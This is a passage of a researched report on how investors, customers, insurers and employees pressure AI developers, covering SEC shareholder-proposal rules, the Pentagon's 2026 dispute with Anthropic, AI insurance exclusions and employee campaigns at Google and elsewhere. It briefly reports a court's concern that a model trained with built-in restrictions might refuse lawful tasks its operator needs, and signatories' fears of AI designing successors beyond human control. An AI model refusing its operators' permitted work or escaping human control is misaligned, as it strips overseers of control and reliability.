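An investor who cares about AI risk could still vote no, because most of these resolutions asked for a report, and one could reasonably doubt that another report would make anyone safer. None set a test that an AI model must pass before release. A resolution that did might address the danger more directly, but boards would probably call it interference in running the business, and it might win even fewer votes.

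A resolution can also work without winning a vote, if the company offers something to get it withdrawn. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that filed the data proposal at Alphabet, withdrew a proposal about renewable energy at Apple after the company agreed to improve some of its disclosures. Vote totals leave out such deals. Resolutions can also get too much credit. Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and later cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on its audit committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* counts this as a proposal moving the company, but offers no evidence that the proposal led Alphabet to create the new committee.

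### The American regulator steps back

Shareholder resolutions are common in America partly because of Rule 14a-8, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial regulator. The rule lets a qualifying shareholder require a company to print a proposal in its voting materials. The company may exclude the proposal on certain grounds, such as that it tries to micromanage the company. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff in advance whether they would object to an exclusion, which gave shareholders some independent check on the company's decision.

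In November 2025 the staff stopped giving their views on almost all such requests. A company could still get a letter of no objection by stating that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out. In August 2026 the staff stopped responding altogether, as the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) explains.

Apple's 2026 ballot had only one shareholder proposal, down from four the year before, and was the first since 2023 without one about AI. Across the market, shareholders filed about 20 percent fewer proposals in the 2025–2026 season, according to Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty*. Companies also filed over 100 fewer notices of exclusion, but the exclusions fell disproportionately on new and revised proposals. This is a problem for AI campaigners, who have to keep rewriting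 their demands as the technology changes.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed to abolish the rule. It argued in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and that state law and companies' own rules should decide the matter. No state currently requires companies to publish shareholders' proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. More than a dozen state treasurers objected that the SEC's changes would weaken shareholders' role in governing companies.

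Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains that without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a proposal at the meeting but would generally have to prepare and send out separate voting materials. The Norwegian fund could easily afford that, but the small religious and ethical funds behind many of these proposals would find it much harder. They would also lose bargaining power, since a company has little reason to make an offer to a shareholder who can't get a proposal onto the ballot. One of the SEC's own arguments for abolishing the rule is that it gives proponents negotiating leverage.

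Investors could still vote against directors, and some have gone to court. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* advises companies to consider how their other shareholders will react before they exclude a proposal, whatever the SEC's staff do.

### What about OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI and Anthropic were still private at the end of 2025, which put them largely beyond the reach of these tools. A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so it can largely choose its shareholders, and a pension fund that wants a vote can't buy shares on the open market. The World Benchmarking Alliance describes AI startups as outside the direct influence of investors in listed shares.

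Institutional investors have an indirect route to OpenAI and Anthropic, because listed companies have put money into both. They can ask Microsoft about OpenAI, or Amazon and Alphabet about Anthropic. Of these three companies, only Microsoft has engaged actively with the AI coalition.

The people who fund a private developer are in a stronger position. Much of their money goes to the company itself, so refusing to invest leaves it with less to spend, while selling existing shares to somebody else does not. They can also make a safety criterion a condition of investing. But a developer with plenty of willing investors can turn down any who set conditions, and investors who want rapid growth are unlikely to ask for anything that slows it.

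When an AI developer lists on a stock market, pension funds can buy its shares and vote on directors, but how much power this gives them depends on the terms. Founders can keep shares with extra votes, as they did at Alphabet and Meta. If the SEC abolishes its rule on shareholder proposals, shareholders may also have no right to put a resolution on the ballot unless the company grants one. Investors who care about AI safety therefore have the most to gain by negotiating over voting rights before a developer lists, while it still wants their money.

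## What can customers and insurers change?

A company that buys from a technology producer can write its demands into the contract, even though it has no voting rights. Unlike shoppers, who can only choose whether to buy the finished product, a large business buyer can specify how a supplier must make it, send inspectors to check, and refuse to pay if the supplier cheats. The possibility of another large order next year also gives the supplier a lasting reason to comply.

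Business buyers rarely impose safety criteria unprompted, because inspections cost money and the harm usually falls on somebody else. Campaigners therefore tend to start by embarrassing the buyer. Insurers should need less persuading, because they pay when something goes wrong.

### From Home Depot's shelves to the forest

Home Depot gave in to the Rainforest Action Network in August 1999 and promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002 and to give preference to certified wood. Inspecting the wood would hardly have been enough to keep that promise, because planks from well-run and ruined forests look much the same.

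The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which environmental groups, timber traders and community organisations founded in 1993, offered a way to tell them apart. Auditors inspect a forest against the FSC's standard, which covers matters such as rare species and the rights of local people. They also check that each sawmill and wholesaler along the way keeps track of the certified wood. A retailer can then specify FSC wood in its orders without visiting a forest. The British chain B&Q, which had made a similar promise in 1991, helped set up the council.

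American timber companies responded with their own certification programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. It was less demanding at first and relied on companies' own reports, but it added outside audits as it competed with the FSC for retailers' approval. How much a producer had to change therefore depended a good deal on which label its customers would accept.

FSC certificates now cover around 160 million hectares, or about 4 percent of the world's forest. Most of that area is in Europe and North America, although alarm about tropical forests did much to start the campaign. This pattern is consistent with joining being cheapest for owners whose forestry was already close to the standard.

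Studies disagree about whether certification reduces tropical deforestation. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) estimated that it reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found no such effect in Mexico. Certification also can't do much about the main cause of tropical deforestation, clearing land for farms, because a rancher who burns a forest to graze cattle has no timber customers to satisfy.

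### What did clothing brands change in Bangladesh?

Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several clothing factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors for Western buyers had approved some of the factories, but their checklists didn't cover the building's structural safety.

Within weeks, clothing brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected each factory and published the results under its name. The brands had to make sure that repairs were financially feasible and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. A factory that refused could therefore lose all its Accord customers at once.

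The brands' promises were also legally binding. Unions could take a brand to arbitration, and did twice. One of the two brands agreed in 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

By autumn 2014 the Accord's engineers had inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, or about 73 per factory. When the first agreement expired in 2018, factories had corrected about 85 percent of the hazards found in the initial inspections. This repair rate is much better evidence than a count of signatories, because engineers went back to check the repairs. It doesn't show what would have happened without the Accord, since the disaster also put pressure on factory owners and the government.

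The economist Laura Boudreau ran a randomised test of one kind of buyer pressure, reported in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). She worked with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 mostly North American companies that was a rival to the Accord. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many factories neglected them. The Alliance began enforcing this law immediately in some of the 84 factories in the study, chosen at random, while the rest served as a comparison.

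The enforcement made factories more likely to comply and slightly improved measures of safety, without reducing wages, employment or productivity. But the gains came mainly from well-managed factories. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. This suggests that a buyer's demand works best on suppliers capable of meeting it. All 84 factories already supplied Alliance members, so the experiment shows the effect of enforcing one more rule, not the effect of the whole programme.

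The clothing brands had two advantages that buyers of AI lack. A few hundred large brands bought from thousands of small factories, whereas thousands of companies buy advanced AI from a handful of developers. Engineers also knew how to tell whether a building was safe, while no one has an equally trusted test of whether an AI model is safe.

### Do business buyers make AI developers promise safety?

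There is little public evidence that customers and insurers change developers' practices. Contracts are mostly confidential, so some buyers may have privately won better terms, but the standard terms heavily favour the developers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI limits its total liability to what the customer paid it in the previous 12 months. Anthropic and others offer comparable terms. Under such terms, if a hospital pays a developer $2 million a year and a faulty model costs it $50 million, the hospital can recover at most $2 million.

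Even very large companies routinely report accepting terms like these, which they would refuse from any other supplier, because otherwise they would have to do without the most advanced AI. The main exception is intellectual property, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect customers against claims such as copyright infringement. These promises reduce customers' financial risk but don't require a model to pass any test.

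The customer with the best-documented safety checks is the Pentagon. Before it uses a new version of Anthropic's model Claude, it and outside cloud companies test the model's security and compare its answers with those of humans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic does not supervise the evaluation. So a customer can inspect a frontier model, at least if it has the Pentagon's money and expertise. But a buyer tests whether a product suits its own purposes, and in 2026 the Pentagon's purposes brought it into conflict with Anthropic.

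### The customer that wanted fewer restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

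In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current AI is too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He also objected that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent that.

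The Pentagon argued that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful military operations to carry out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that the military can't plan properly if a vendor it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. This is a reasonable worry about any essential supplier, but it is a better argument for choosing another supplier than for punishing this one.

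At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of whom had raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use a law on essential production to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

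Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase them out. Within about a week the Treasury and several other departments had withdrawn Claude or begun to. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later called this a "secondary boycott". The animal rights activists did roughly the same thing when they targeted the testing company's bank and insurance broker.

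Buyers can use their leverage to remove a safety criterion as well as to impose one. Campaigners usually hope that a powerful customer will impose a criterion on a reluctant producer, but in this case the producer already had one and the customer tried to remove it.

### What did OpenAI agree to?

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's deadline. It said that it too had red lines, against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But the wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allowed the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes" and tied most of the limits to existing law and policy. For example, it prohibited the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control.

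OpenAI argued that its safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's because they did not depend on the contract alone. It said its models would run only in the cloud and not on weapons, its own safety filters would stay in place, and its staff with security clearance would be involved. It also said the contract referred to the laws as they stood, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. OpenAI had a point about enforcement, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude and its ban on certain uses was only a contractual promise.

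Many users and some of the industry's own staff were unconvinced. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording under which its models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

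The new wording was a substantive change because it covered the purchased data that Amodei had warned about. But it applies only to intentional surveillance, so the two sides could disagree about information on Americans that the Pentagon collects while looking for something else. It added nothing on weapons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributed the change to a widespread backlash and reported on 3 March that the two sides had not yet formally signed it.

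The concession probably required little of OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, so both sides could accept the wording without giving up anything they had said they wanted.

### How big was the ChatGPT boycott?

On Saturday 28 February, 295 percent more Americans deleted the ChatGPT app than on the day before. The average daily change over the previous 30 days had been 9 percent. These figures come from Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, which uses estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower. The estimates do not include the number of people who deleted the app.

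The table shows how American use of the two apps changed from one day to the next, in percent.

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14 | −13 | −5 |
| Claude downloads | +37 | +51 | Not published |
| ChatGPT daily users | Not published | −13 | −5 |
| Claude daily users | +12 | +5 | +8 |

On 2 March Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time, by Sensor Tower's estimate. But ChatGPT's daily users in America were only about 2 percent below the previous week's level, so much of the weekend fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Lee also notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. At that ratio, OpenAI might barely notice if 1 percent of ChatGPT's users moved to Claude, but Claude's audience would grow by 60 percent.

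The organisers of the QuitGPT campaign claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* explains that this figure included people who shared a message or registered on the website, as well as those who cancelled a subscription.

### Did the effect last?

The surge in deletions seems to have faded over the next two months but not ended. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Uninstall Rate Up 132% Year Over Year as Competition Bites*, a second-hand report of Sensor Tower's figures, puts uninstalls in March 413 percent above their level a year earlier, and uninstalls in April 132 percent above. An app with more users will also have more deletions, so part of the increase may be unrelated to the boycott.

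Claude may have kept some of its new users. In three successive surveys of American adults in March and April, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found that 3.0, 4.4 and 4.3 percent had used Claude in the past week. The upward trend was barely statistically significant, and all three surveys took place after the boycott began, so they can't measure how many users Claude gained in the first few days.

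ChatGPT was already losing market share before anyone organised against it. Its share of the American market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. Its share of the traffic that chatbots send to other websites was 76.85 percent in April 2026, the lowest on record. TechRadar reported that Google's Gemini was still growing by that measure, while Claude's recent spike had begun to subside.

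Claude was also rising in Apple's App Store before the dispute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Claude had climbed from 42nd place into the top ten after its Super Bowl advertisements. The boycott probably explains the sudden jump at the end of February, but its effect on Claude's later growth is much harder to determine.

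OpenAI changed its contract three days after announcing it, long before anyone could tell whether the customers would come back. This fits King's research on earlier boycotts, in which bad publicity mattered more than lost sales. But OpenAI also faced criticism from the press and its own staff that weekend, so we can't credit the boycott alone. The campaign also did not end the contract that had made people angry.

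### Can the government punish a developer for its restrictions?

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and two courts have reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of the designations, along with the wider restrictions on Anthropic. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. The judge noted that a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, that they were "very close" to a deal.

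On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic could train its restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on the model would "fail to engage" when needed. The majority also thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

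The California court had found that Anthropic can't reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. That finding is compatible with the appeals court's worry, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks before handing it over. The Pentagon's own tests ought to catch many such refusals, though perhaps not all.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. Under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a threat to national security. If the ruling stands, other developers will have a reason not to build in limits that the military might dislike.

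For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the surviving order as binding. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

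Keeping the two restrictions has cost Anthropic billions of dollars in lost business by its own estimate, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The company could still rely on other customers, since it says the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. The government also remained interested in its products. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities.

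### How an insurer can set a safety criterion

Most large businesses need insurance to operate, so insurers can influence companies that campaigners cannot reach. An insurer can charge a risky customer more, require it to take precautions, or refuse to cover it. In 1896 American fire insurers founded the association that still writes many of the country's fire codes. CSIS explains that governments give these codes legal force, while insurers reinforce them by grading how strictly each community applies them and basing the price of cover on the grade.

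Insurance claims helped change how anaesthetists monitor patients. In the early 1980s, the insurer of Harvard's teaching hospitals was paying out far more for anaesthesia accidents than expected from the small number of anaesthetists it covered. Anaesthetists who reviewed the claims found that many patients had been short of oxygen without anybody noticing in time. In 1985 the hospitals adopted a minimum standard that required an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted a similar national standard the next year.

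John Eichhorn, who helped write the Harvard standard, later counted major accidents among relatively healthy patients. He found 10 in about 757,000 operations before the standard and one in about 244,000 afterwards. At the old rate, we would expect about three in the later period, so the drop in these figures alone could be due to chance. Anaesthesia did become much safer over the following decades, but better drugs and equipment also contributed.

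The Harvard insurer had years of claims to learn from. Its losses were largely independent, since an accident in one operating theatre did not cause another elsewhere, and hospitals could not easily do without cover. Insurers of AI have neither a long record of claims nor largely independent losses, and it isn't clear how easily their customers could do without cover.

### Why are insurers excluding AI?

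Since 1 January 2026, new standard wording has let American insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms that many insurers use, wrote it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three forms. The broadest excludes injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. Another excludes only harms such as defamation, and the third applies to harm from a company's products or completed work.

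Some insurers have written wider exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley wrote one for policies covering directors' liability and professional mistakes that excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The insurer would have grounds to refuse to pay even if the person suing a company only alleged that it had used AI.

More than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests, according to CSIS. But insurers that get approval may not use the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it. In July, one of the people who wrote the standard forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Competition may hold insurers back, because a policy that excludes AI is less attractive to a business that uses it everywhere.

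Insurers have good reasons to be wary. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared generative AI with nine standard conditions for an insurable risk and found that the technology clearly failed three. It failed one because underwriters, who decide what to insure and at what price, often can't tell which AI models a customer is running or whether its safety controls exist. The customers most eager for cover may therefore be the riskiest. Past losses are little help in setting a price, since they range from 812 Canadian dollars for a wrong answer by an airline's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

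Insurance can also fail when many customers could suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. It should expect to pay about $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $25 million, so a reserve of that size would almost always be enough. If all 1,000 companies rely on the same AI model and a single defect would hit all of them, the insurer has a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion. The expected loss is still $10 million, but a $1 billion loss would bankrupt an insurer with the same reserve.

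### What do insurers ask for when they do cover AI?

A few specialists offer insurance with conditions attached. Before insuring a company, underwriters at Beazley ask structured questions about how it governs its AI. Munich Re agrees a target for accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays out if the system falls short. It has itself evaluated one such product, a mortgage-screening tool. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and combines audits against it with insurance of up to $50 million per customer.

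Munich Re's approach is the closest to a safety criterion, because it depends on how the system performs. A questionnaire mainly checks whether a company has the right policies, so a company can easily do well on it without following them. Even the performance test covers only what the customer pays to insure, so a mortgage tool could meet its accuracy target and still treat some applicants unfairly.

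*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* urges other insurers to follow the example of cyber insurers by setting conditions for AI coverage instead of excluding AI. Cyber insurers send applicants long questionnaires about their security and reduce premiums for good safeguards. The paper argues that this has raised standards in many companies.

Insurance against hacking has a less encouraging record. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who conclude that these insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and arguably helped to finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms. CSIS favours more insurance but concedes that the market developed without reliable ways to check what customers were doing. It recommends a national database of AI incidents and licensed independent inspectors, which would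 give AI insurers some of what the Harvard insurer had.

Exclusions could still help safety campaigners indirectly. A bank that can't insure its use of AI has a stronger reason to ask the developer for test results or demand that it accept more liability. The bank might also use less AI, or keep using it without insurance. The exclusion forms are too new for anyone to know which response is most common.

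Insurers also can't yet discipline the developers. OpenAI is reportedly insured for up to $300 million against emerging AI risks, far less than the claims it faces. OpenAI and Anthropic have both looked into setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the businesses they insure. Harvard's insurer was a captive too, but it covered many hospitals, and each had a reason to care about accidents at the others. A developer that insures only itself has nobody to impose conditions on it. A captive shared by several developers might work more like Harvard's, if they could agree to let outsiders inspect their models.

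Even a well-informed insurer has little reason to worry about losses above the limit of its policy. If it has promised to pay at most $50 million, an accident that does $50 billion of damage costs it no more than one that does $50 million. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make liability insurance compulsory for AI companies, on the model of nuclear power. Insurers could then refuse cover to a developer that failed a safety test. But private insurers would not take on the whole risk of nuclear power, and they would cover commercial plants only after Congress provided a federal backstop in 1957.

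## What can employees change from inside?

Employees who build and test AI models know how their company does that work, while insurers struggle to price AI risk partly because they can't see it. These employees also know which managers make a decision, who privately doubts it and which arguments have worked before. *Cultivating dispersed collectivity* cites a 2016 review of activism in and around organisations, by the management scholars Forrest Briscoe and Abhinav Gupta, for the view that this knowledge helps employees mobilise colleagues more effectively than outside activists can.

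Employees depend on the company they are trying to change. It can dismiss them or pass them over for promotion, and many of them share its goals. Someone who joined an AI developer to make AI safer may hesitate to do anything that would help a less careful rival.

### What makes managers listen?

Employees who are expensive to replace have the most leverage. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Briscoe and Gupta advise activists to build a coalition of these employees and express a demand in terms the company already uses. At Nike, for example, employees who wanted greener suppliers added a sustainability category to the system that already rated suppliers on cost, quality and punctuality.

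Briscoe and Gupta report that employees choose quieter methods more often than walkouts, which get most of the news coverage, and they think persuasion may achieve more. In 2018 a group of Nike managers informally surveyed colleagues about sexism and racism at work. Executives then felt compelled to investigate, and several senior people lost their positions. The same year, 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Google changed its staff handbook to discourage further activism, and 45 employees later documented retaliation such as demotion.

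It isn't clear from these cases which approach works better, because quiet efforts that fail rarely become case studies. Public pressure sometimes works too. Amazon pledged to eliminate its carbon emissions by 2040 after thousands of employees used their shares to file a resolution.

Moral outrage also doesn't seem to push employees to act the way it pushes outside activists, according to research co-written by Brayden King and described in Kellogg Insight. A message that draws people to a march may therefore fail to motivate employees.

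### How did employees win partner benefits?

The best-documented success of employee activism is the spread of health benefits for same-sex partners through the Fortune 500 in the 1990s and 2000s. In 1994 two employees at Ford risked their jobs by telling the company they were gay and asking it to recognise a group for gay employees. The group started a year later. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review credits employees at Ford, General Motors and Chrysler with persuading all three companies to adopt the benefits.

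In *Working It Out*, the sociologist Nicole Raeburn found that most companies that adopted the benefits did so only after pressure from gay, lesbian and bisexual employees. The research included surveys of 94 companies and interviews with 69 employee networks.

Chuang, Church and Hu estimate in *Effects of Movements and Opportunities* that Fortune 500 companies with such a group adopted the benefits at 9.77 times the rate of companies without one. If 1 percent of companies without a group adopted the benefits in a given year, we would expect nearly 10 percent of otherwise similar companies with a group to do so.

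That estimate is probably too high, because a company that tolerates a gay employee group is likely to be friendlier to gay staff already. Chuang and colleagues tried to correct for this, but they predicted which companies would have a group from much the same information they used to predict adoption, such as company size and state law. Their correction could easily miss the effect of a sympathetic chief executive.

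Employee groups made less difference where a few outside organisations received most of the state's donations for gay rights advocacy. Where donations were one standard deviation more concentrated, the advantage of having a group was about two-fifths smaller. Chuang and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that inside and outside activists can partly substitute for each other, since both reduce managers' resistance.

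Companies also adopted the benefits faster when other employers praised the benefits' practical advantages in the press, while moral arguments made no measurable difference. Activists had a good source of such endorsements in the Mayflower Group, a club of large companies, including Xerox and FedEx, that compared management practices. When several members adopted the benefits, employees at rival companies could cite those companies as proof that the benefits made business sense.

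Support from managers can limit what activists ask for. For *Passion with an umbrella*, Scully and Segal (2002) interviewed 39 activists in nine employee groups at one division of a technology company. The activists described management as an "umbrella" that both protected and constrained them. Scully and Segal still defend piecemeal change and warn against too much cynicism about companies co-opting their activists.

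A new owner can also undo what employees have won. When Exxon took over Mobil in December 1999, it revoked Mobil's partner benefits and its explicit ban on anti-gay discrimination, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The following June, a proposal to offer the benefits won only 8.2 percent of the shareholder vote.

### Project Maven and Google's principles

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage, in a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens resigned the next month, though a later account in the same magazine says "several". Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reports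 that the company published a set of AI principles days later.

The principles ruled out Google's pursuit of weapons, surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", and technology whose purpose went against international law and human rights. They still left Google considerable discretion, although it called them "concrete standards". The weapons clause covered technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and software that analyses drone footage arguably has a different purpose. Google also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The principles gave nobody outside the company power to enforce them.

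On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its categorical pledges on weapons and surveillance, less than seven years after making them. The American privacy group EPIC says in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that vague language replaced them. In *Responsible AI*, Google cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together.

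Employees tried again in April 2026, when Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. More than 600, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse, according to SpaceWar's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), but Google made the deal.

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's agreement with the Pentagon allows its technology to be used for "any lawful purpose". The agreement says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts said this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, said Google would have to remove technical safeguards that prevented a lawful use.

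### Why did the second protest fail?

A targeted company weighs the risk of conceding against the disruption a protest causes, and both had shifted against the employees. Refusing the Pentagon had become riskier, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms and the government had punished Anthropic for declining them. The protest was also less disruptive. The letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures, compared with thousands in 2018, and a Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal.

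Google had also made organising harder. Laura Nolan, who resigned from the company over Maven, told Fortune that it had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs across the industry had weakened employees too, and companies had begun to think AI might replace some engineers.

Comparing Google's pledge with partner benefits suggests why some of employees' gains last longer than others, though one company's history can't show how long they usually last. People who used the benefits would notice at once if a company withdrew them. As more companies offered them, a company without them was at a growing disadvantage in recruiting. Google's pledge, by contrast, became harder to keep as competitors took on military work, and most employees couldn't see whether the company was keeping it.

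### Can employees of rival companies act together?

If competition discourages companies from showing restraint, employees of rival companies can try to get all of them to keep the same limits. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. They urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. Both companies signed deals with the Pentagon anyway, although OpenAI soon tightened its contract.

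A much more senior group signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. It had more than 1,200 signatories from leading AI companies within a day, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

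The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" AI development. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many signatories he had spoken to wanted the option to pause later rather than a pause now.

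Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that a developer slowing down alone loses ground to its rivals, while the dangerous work continues elsewhere. Every developer might prefer a joint slowdown and still have no reason to go first. A verifiable agreement would help, because each company would slow down only if the others did.

That is a good reason to ask the government for help, but it is also convenient for companies, which can endorse the statement and keep building as before. A more demanding statement would have specified which other companies had to join a slowdown, and what checks would be enough, before the signatories' employers would take part. A company that made that promise would lose little if its rivals refused. It is also hard to call an employees' letter pressure from below when a chief executive has signed it.

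### What did employees warn about in late 2026?

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon used both exit (leaving) and voice (speaking up), while Hubinger used only voice.

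Coxon did not think Anthropic was cutting corners on safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company into taking greater risks. This limited his leverage, because he was not objecting to a particular practice that Anthropic could change to win him back.

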